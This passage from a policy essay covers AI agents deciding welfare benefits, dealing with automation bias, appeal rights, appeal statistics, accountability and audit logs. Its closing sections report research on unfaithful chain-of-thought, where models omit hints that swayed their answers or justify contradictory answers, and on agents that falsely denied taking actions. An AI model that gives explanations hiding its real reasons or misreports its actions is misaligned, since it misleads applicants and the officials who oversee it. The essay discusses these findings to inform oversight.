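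This approach takes longer, so an agency might use it for only some cases. Hiding the proposal in a random tenth of the 12,000 escalated cases would take 200 extra hours a month if each of these took 30 minutes instead of 20. The agency could then measure how much the proposals influence its staff. Suppose caseworkers reach the agent's answer in 95 percent of cases when they can see it and 80 percent when they can't. Since the agency chose the cases at random, the 15-point gap is a good estimate of the effect of seeing the proposal.

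The gap doesn't show whether the effect is harmful, because the agent may have been right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the correct outcome. Agencies can avoid this problem for factual questions by giving reviewers invented files with known errors. For example, a file might include a hospital letter covering four days and an agent's summary that puts it at fifteen. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* recommends testing whether people still detect a model's failures after repeated exposure to it, so agencies should repeat these tests long after training ends.

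Hiding the proposal does not remove a caseworker's own prejudice. The Dutch police officers who followed advice that matched their intuition would have had the same intuition without the advice. An agency could test for this kind of bias by giving several caseworkers the same invented file with one irrelevant detail changed, such as the applicant's name, and comparing their answers.

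## How people contest automated decisions and who answers for them

Caseworkers can correct only the mistakes that reach them. If an AI agent wrongly concludes with high confidence that eleven days is too long to recover from a hospital stay, it will reject the mother's excuse without escalating it, and a random sample will probably miss her file. She can still escalate the case herself by appealing, which can bring even a high-confidence mistake to an official. But she has to learn of the decision, work out what is wrong with it and manage without the money until someone answers.

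### What an appeal needs

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court set the standard for stopping welfare payments. New York City sent recipients a letter explaining its reasons at least seven days before stopping their payments. They could object in writing to a senior official, but they could get a hearing in person only after the payments had stopped. The court found no fault with the letters but held that recipients must get a hearing before payments stop, because an eligible person might otherwise lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting.

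At the hearing, recipients must be able to speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person who decides must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and should state the reasons and evidence for the conclusion. The court considered written objections unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write them well and couldn't get professional help. It also thought recipients could not safely rely on caseworkers to present their side, because the caseworkers had usually gathered the facts against them. The same objection applies to an agent that refuses the mother and then summarizes her case for the appeal.

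| What the person needs | What this means when an agent made the decision |
|---|---|
| Notice | A letter that reaches her before her payments stop |
| Reasons | Every ground for the refusal, so that she doesn't win on one and then lose on another |
| Access to the record | The documents the agent read, the messages it sent and the instructions it followed |
| A reviewer who can change the outcome | An official who did not approve the refusal and can depart from the agent's instructions |
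| Payment in the meantime | Benefits that continue until the official decides |

The last requirement is the most expensive. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing and could not get the money back. The majority agreed that most of it would be lost but gave more weight to the needs of eligible recipients. Suppose the mother's benefits are worth $100 a week and her appeal takes 35 weeks. If payments stop and she wins, her family has gone without $3,500 of food assistance. If they continue and she loses, the state may have lost $3,500. Faster hearings, which the court recommended, reduce both losses.

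*Goldberg* helps only people who already receive a benefit, since a new applicant has no payments to continue. Recipients can also lose this protection by missing a deadline. If the mother's program continued payments only for people who appealed within ten days of the notice, she could miss the deadline while in the hospital.

### Due process for software

A hearing is less useful when nobody in the room knows how the software reached its decision. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Citron noted that American law has one set of safeguards for deciding individual cases and another for making general rules. She argued that automated systems do both at once without the safeguards of either. Colorado's benefits software, for example, included a question about whether people seeking food stamps were "beggars." Citron thought the question arguably created a new rule, which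 should have gone through public consultation.

She proposed that every system keep an audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each small decision and who entered the facts. Colorado's and Texas's systems had none. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also found that missing audit trails made automated benefit decisions difficult to challenge. MiDAS and the Arkansas care algorithm later left people with results that, similarly, nobody could explain to them.

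Citron also wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias and to explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer. She cited experiments in which people trained about this bias were more likely to check a system's suggestions.

Citron's third proposal was that courts deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost should count everyone affected by a software fault, because a single correction helps them all. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts have decided how much process to require by weighing what the person could lose and how much an extra safeguard would reduce errors against the burden on the government. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to examine the software that cost the mother $200. The examination isn't worth it for her case alone. But if the same fault took $200 from each of 5,000 households, their total loss would be $1 million.

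Audit trails would not solve every problem. Citron named Australia as a country that had already adopted them, and Robodebt began there seven years later. A full record of its calculations would have shown the income averaging, but a recipient would still have needed to know that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

### How few people appeal

Britain's main disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment, has unusually complete figures on appeals. Claimants who disagree with a decision must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. Officials make these decisions, so the figures show how people use appeals, not how often software is wrong. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025.

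| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Initial decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million |
| Decisions that claimants asked the department to reconsider | 20% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% |
| Initial decisions that claimants appealed | 7% |
| Appeals in which the department gave way before the hearing | 19% |
| Decisions at a hearing that the tribunal changed in the claimant's favor | 65% |
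| All initial decisions that a tribunal changed at a hearing | 3% |

The 7 percent understates how often disappointed people appeal, because more than half of the decisions granted the benefit. As the last two rows show, tribunals changed most of the decisions they heard, but these were only 3 percent of all initial decisions.

People who appealed after a review of an existing award did even better. Tribunals changed 80 percent of the review decisions they heard, and the department conceded 45 percent of appeals before the hearing. Claimants appealed only 4 percent of review decisions, although most reviews left the award unchanged or increased it.

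Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, found that compulsory reconsideration keeps the tribunal's workload much smaller. The tribunal would have received at least three times as many cases if everyone who asked for reconsideration had gone straight to it, though this is an upper limit. Roughly 30 to 40 percent of all requests came from people who lost at reconsideration and then gave up, and nobody knows how many of them would have won at the tribunal.

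Between the 2019–20 and 2025–26 financial years, the share of unsuccessful reconsiderations that led to an appeal fell from 52 to 44 percent, and the success rate of appeals fell from 76 to 65 percent. If more people with weak cases had been dropping out, the success rate should have risen. The people who did not appeal may still have had weak cases, because other changes, such as a different mix of claimants, could have lowered the success rate.

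Waiting may discourage people too. The typical reconsideration took about six weeks in April 2026, and social security appeals took an average of 35 weeks more. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* notes that reconsideration doesn't protect the original award, so claimants who ask for more also risk losing money they already receive.

Reconsideration seemed to work better when officials looked for missing facts. In 2019, DWP staff began contacting claimants to collect more evidence at this stage. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January to 39 percent in December. There was no comparison group, so the rise may have had other causes, but it fits the evidence from unemployment insurance that incomplete files lead to premature refusals.

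### Why a low appeal rate doesn't show that decisions are right

A low appeal rate does not prove that the decisions people left unchallenged were sound. In Medicare Advantage, a set of private US health plans for older and disabled people, insurers must approve some treatments in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5 percent of the denials were appealed, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

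The share of all denials that they reversed was therefore:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or 9.3%

The appeal records are consistent with anywhere from 9.3 to 80.7 percent of all denials being open to reversal. The share is 9.3 percent if every denial that nobody appealed would have been upheld on appeal, and 80.7 percent if those denials were as weak as the ones people did appeal.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, since the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. Appeal rates vary by insurer, from 1.6 percent of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9 percent at CVS. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports later figures, with reversal rates of 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the insurance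 plans sold on public marketplaces.

To estimate how many unchallenged decisions are wrong, someone has to check a random sample of them. SNAP reviewers already do this for cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits, and calculate a "case and procedural error rate." The USDA Food and Nutrition Service put the national rate at 44.5 percent for fiscal year 2023.

The 44.5 percent rate includes late action and faulty procedure, so it isn't the share of those households that were eligible. A missing or defective notice counts as an error even when the refusal was correct. But a defective notice can also prevent an appeal, so these procedural mistakes help to hide wrong decisions. An agency that wanted to know how often its AI agent wrongly refuses people would have to report wrong refusals separately.

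### Who can answer for a choice

Answering for a decision means being able to explain it, correct it and face consequences if it was wrong. When an AI agent is involved, these responsibilities may be split among different people. A caseworker who signed the decision to refuse the mother may face her complaint without being able to explain the agent's reasoning. The vendor may be able to fix the fault but have no duty to her, and the company that trained the model may not know about her at all.

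The mother can appeal without first finding out which of them was at fault, because the agency had the legal power to decide her case and should answer to her for all of it. The agency still needs to find out so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

| Possible cause of her refusal | Who made the choice | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions defined "good cause" too narrowly | The agency's policy staff | The instructions in force that day |
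| The agent had no way to ask for a doctor's note | The vendor or technical staff who connected its tools | A list of the agent's tools and permissions |
| The model tends to disbelieve statements without proof | The developer that trained it and the agency that selected it | Tests on invented files that differ only in the proof supplied |
| The agent misread the hospital letter | Nobody chose this, so the official in charge of the agent must answer | The letter itself and a record of what the agent extracted |
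| A caseworker approved the refusal without reading the file | The caseworker and the manager who set the workload | A record of which documents the caseworker opened |

Responsibility for the third cause is the hardest to assign. A developer can fairly reply that it never trained the model to judge late income reports, and the agency can reply that it never asked for a model biased toward suspicion. But the agency could have tested the model on such reports before using it, so it should answer for choosing the model without doing so.

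Contracts determine how much an agency can demand from its vendor. Citron warned that a contractor may leave out an audit trail to save money, and that a company trying to submit the lowest bid is unlikely to budget for testing. Contractors did not adequately test Colorado's or Texas's system before it went live. An agency can avoid some of these problems by requiring an audit trail and testing in the contract, and by refusing to accept a system that fails its tests.

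Bell points out that an agency that replaces frontline officials with algorithms may only trade one management problem for another. Its leaders must now supervise data specialists, whose work they may understand even less than they understood caseworkers' work.

### Controls on designers and vendors

Bovens and Zouridis saw this problem in 2002. They regarded system design as a form of legislation, so they wanted parliament to be able to check it and the public to be able to read it. Most of their proposals have a modern counterpart.

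| Proposal in 2002 | Counterpart for an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review how new rules will work in software before agencies use them, and report on the systems each year | An impact assessment before launch, as in Canada | The agency usually assesses itself |
| Supervision by parliament, the national audit office or a separate authority | Independent audits | Auditors need access to real cases as well as documents |
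| Hardship clauses, which allow exceptions to an unjust result | An official with the power to depart from the agent's instructions | Somebody has to notice the hardship |
| A charter promising that an employee will assess a person's situation on request | A right to a human decision, such as the one in Article 22 of the GDPR | It helps only people who ask |
| Panels of clients who help to refine the system | Boards that suggest test cases and comment on the design | The agency can ignore them |
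| Decision trees and checklists on the internet | Public registers of algorithms and published instructions | Instructions don't show how a model will interpret them |

A hardship clause could have helped the Dutch parents who had to repay their whole childcare allowance, if officials had been willing to use it.

Publishing the rules could have exposed Robodebt's averaging, but it works less well for an agent. Anyone can follow a decision tree to its result, but with an instruction to "accept a good reason for late reporting", the result depends on the model. Citron's idea of a testing suite would work better. Independent experts would invent cases, including unusual ones, and specify the expected outcomes. The agency would run these cases before launch, during use and whenever the policy changed. With an agent, it should also run them whenever the model changes. If the agency published the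 results, the public would learn more than from the instructions alone. The agency should keep some of the cases secret so that a vendor can't design the system just to pass them.

Logs are the modern audit trail. A useful log for the mother's case would list the documents the agent opened, the searches it ran, the messages it sent, the rule it applied and the version of the model. States that want federal approval for AI in SNAP already have to plan for such audits. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. But a log can prove only that the agent opened the hospital letter, not that the letter affected the decision.

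There is little evidence that any of these controls reduces wrongful denials. Canada's public register describes the government's AI systems, but applicants can't learn from it whether a system treated them correctly. The experiments on automation bias that Citron cites support training for reviewers, but the subjects were not hearing officers in benefit appeals.

SNAP is a more discouraging example. Reviewers have checked its denials and published the results for years, yet the error rate rose from 23 percent in fiscal year 2016 to about 45 percent in 2023. FRAC (2026) gives a rate of 43.81 percent for 2024, with 14 states above 50 percent. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table for that year lists rates of 18.4 percent for Idaho and 82.3 percent for Georgia.

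These figures show that measuring and publishing errors was not enough to bring the error rate down, although it might have risen further without the audits. A high rate doesn't raise a state's share of benefit costs. An audit of an AI agent would probably need consequences, such as a duty to reopen similar cases or to suspend automatic refusals when the error rate passes a set limit.

### Is the explanation the real reason?

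Bovens and Zouridis accepted that a large welfare state could no longer justify its decisions to each person. A language model seems to remove that obstacle, since it can write every applicant a clear letter at almost no cost. But the letter may be a plausible account that the model produced after reaching its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what led to the decision.

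Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether the reasoning that models write out before answering includes what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

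In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and then whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both questions or no to both, and defended each answer with a plausible argument. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

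The two results are compatible because a model can be consistent on ordinary questions and still leave out an influence it has no reason to mention. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and questions with correct answers, so an agency would need to test its current model on its own kind of case. Research from 2026 has found related problems in work closer to that of a benefits office. The explanations of denials in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* often left out real causes, and some agents in *AgentAbstain* falsely denied taking actions. An agency can use logs to catch false claims about actions, but not to find missing reasons.

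Officials also give reasons that differ from their motives. A caseworker who distrusts people with irregular pay can refuse a mother's claim and write that she lacked proof of her illness. The law deals with this partly by holding the agency to the reason it stated. The agency has to defend that reason, and the mother can defeat it with a doctor's note. What first led the caseworker or the AI agent to refuse her matters less for this purpose.

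An unfaithful explanation does more harm when the hidden reason is unlawful or unfair. Suppose the agent demands a doctor's note from people with irregular pay but accepts everyone else's claims without one. Each refusal letter would give a legally acceptable reason, and an official who read only the mother's file would find nothing wrong. The agency could detect the pattern only by comparing many cases or by giving the agent two copies of her file that differed only in how regular her pay was.

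An appeal body could use a similar test on a single case by running the mother's file again with a doctor's note added. If the agent still refused her, the missing note was not the full reason. The agency would have to keep the same version of the model and repeat the test several times, because an agent's answers can vary between runs.

The explanation is more reliable when fixed rules determine the outcome and the language model only translates what the applicant wrote into inputs for those rules. The list of rules applied is then the actual basis for the decision. The translation can still be wrong, but the applicant can check it. If the record wrongly states that she had "no medical reason" for the delay, she can see the mistake without knowing anything about the model.

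### When people accept a machine's decision

People have less reason to appeal a decision they trust, even if it is wrong. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested what makes an automated decision seem trustworthy. Participants read about either a refused visa, which involved little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, which involved more. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection did. The effects differed between the two scenarios, but the scenarios also differed in subject and in the seriousness of the accusation, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from discretion.

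Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees considered an algorithm fairer than a manager for simple personnel decisions about themselves, and a manager fairer for complex ones. This suggests that people might accept an agent's calculation of the mother's benefit more readily than its judgment of her excuse. But a complex decision may involve little discretion, and choosing a date for restoring benefits involves discretion even though it isn't complex.

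Both studies used hypothetical decisions, and people may react differently when they lose their own food assistance. Opinions may also have changed as people got used to AI agents. The finding about explanations matters most for appeals, because if a clear letter increases trust even when it omits the real reason, an agency could receive fewer appeals after introducing an AI agent without making better decisions.
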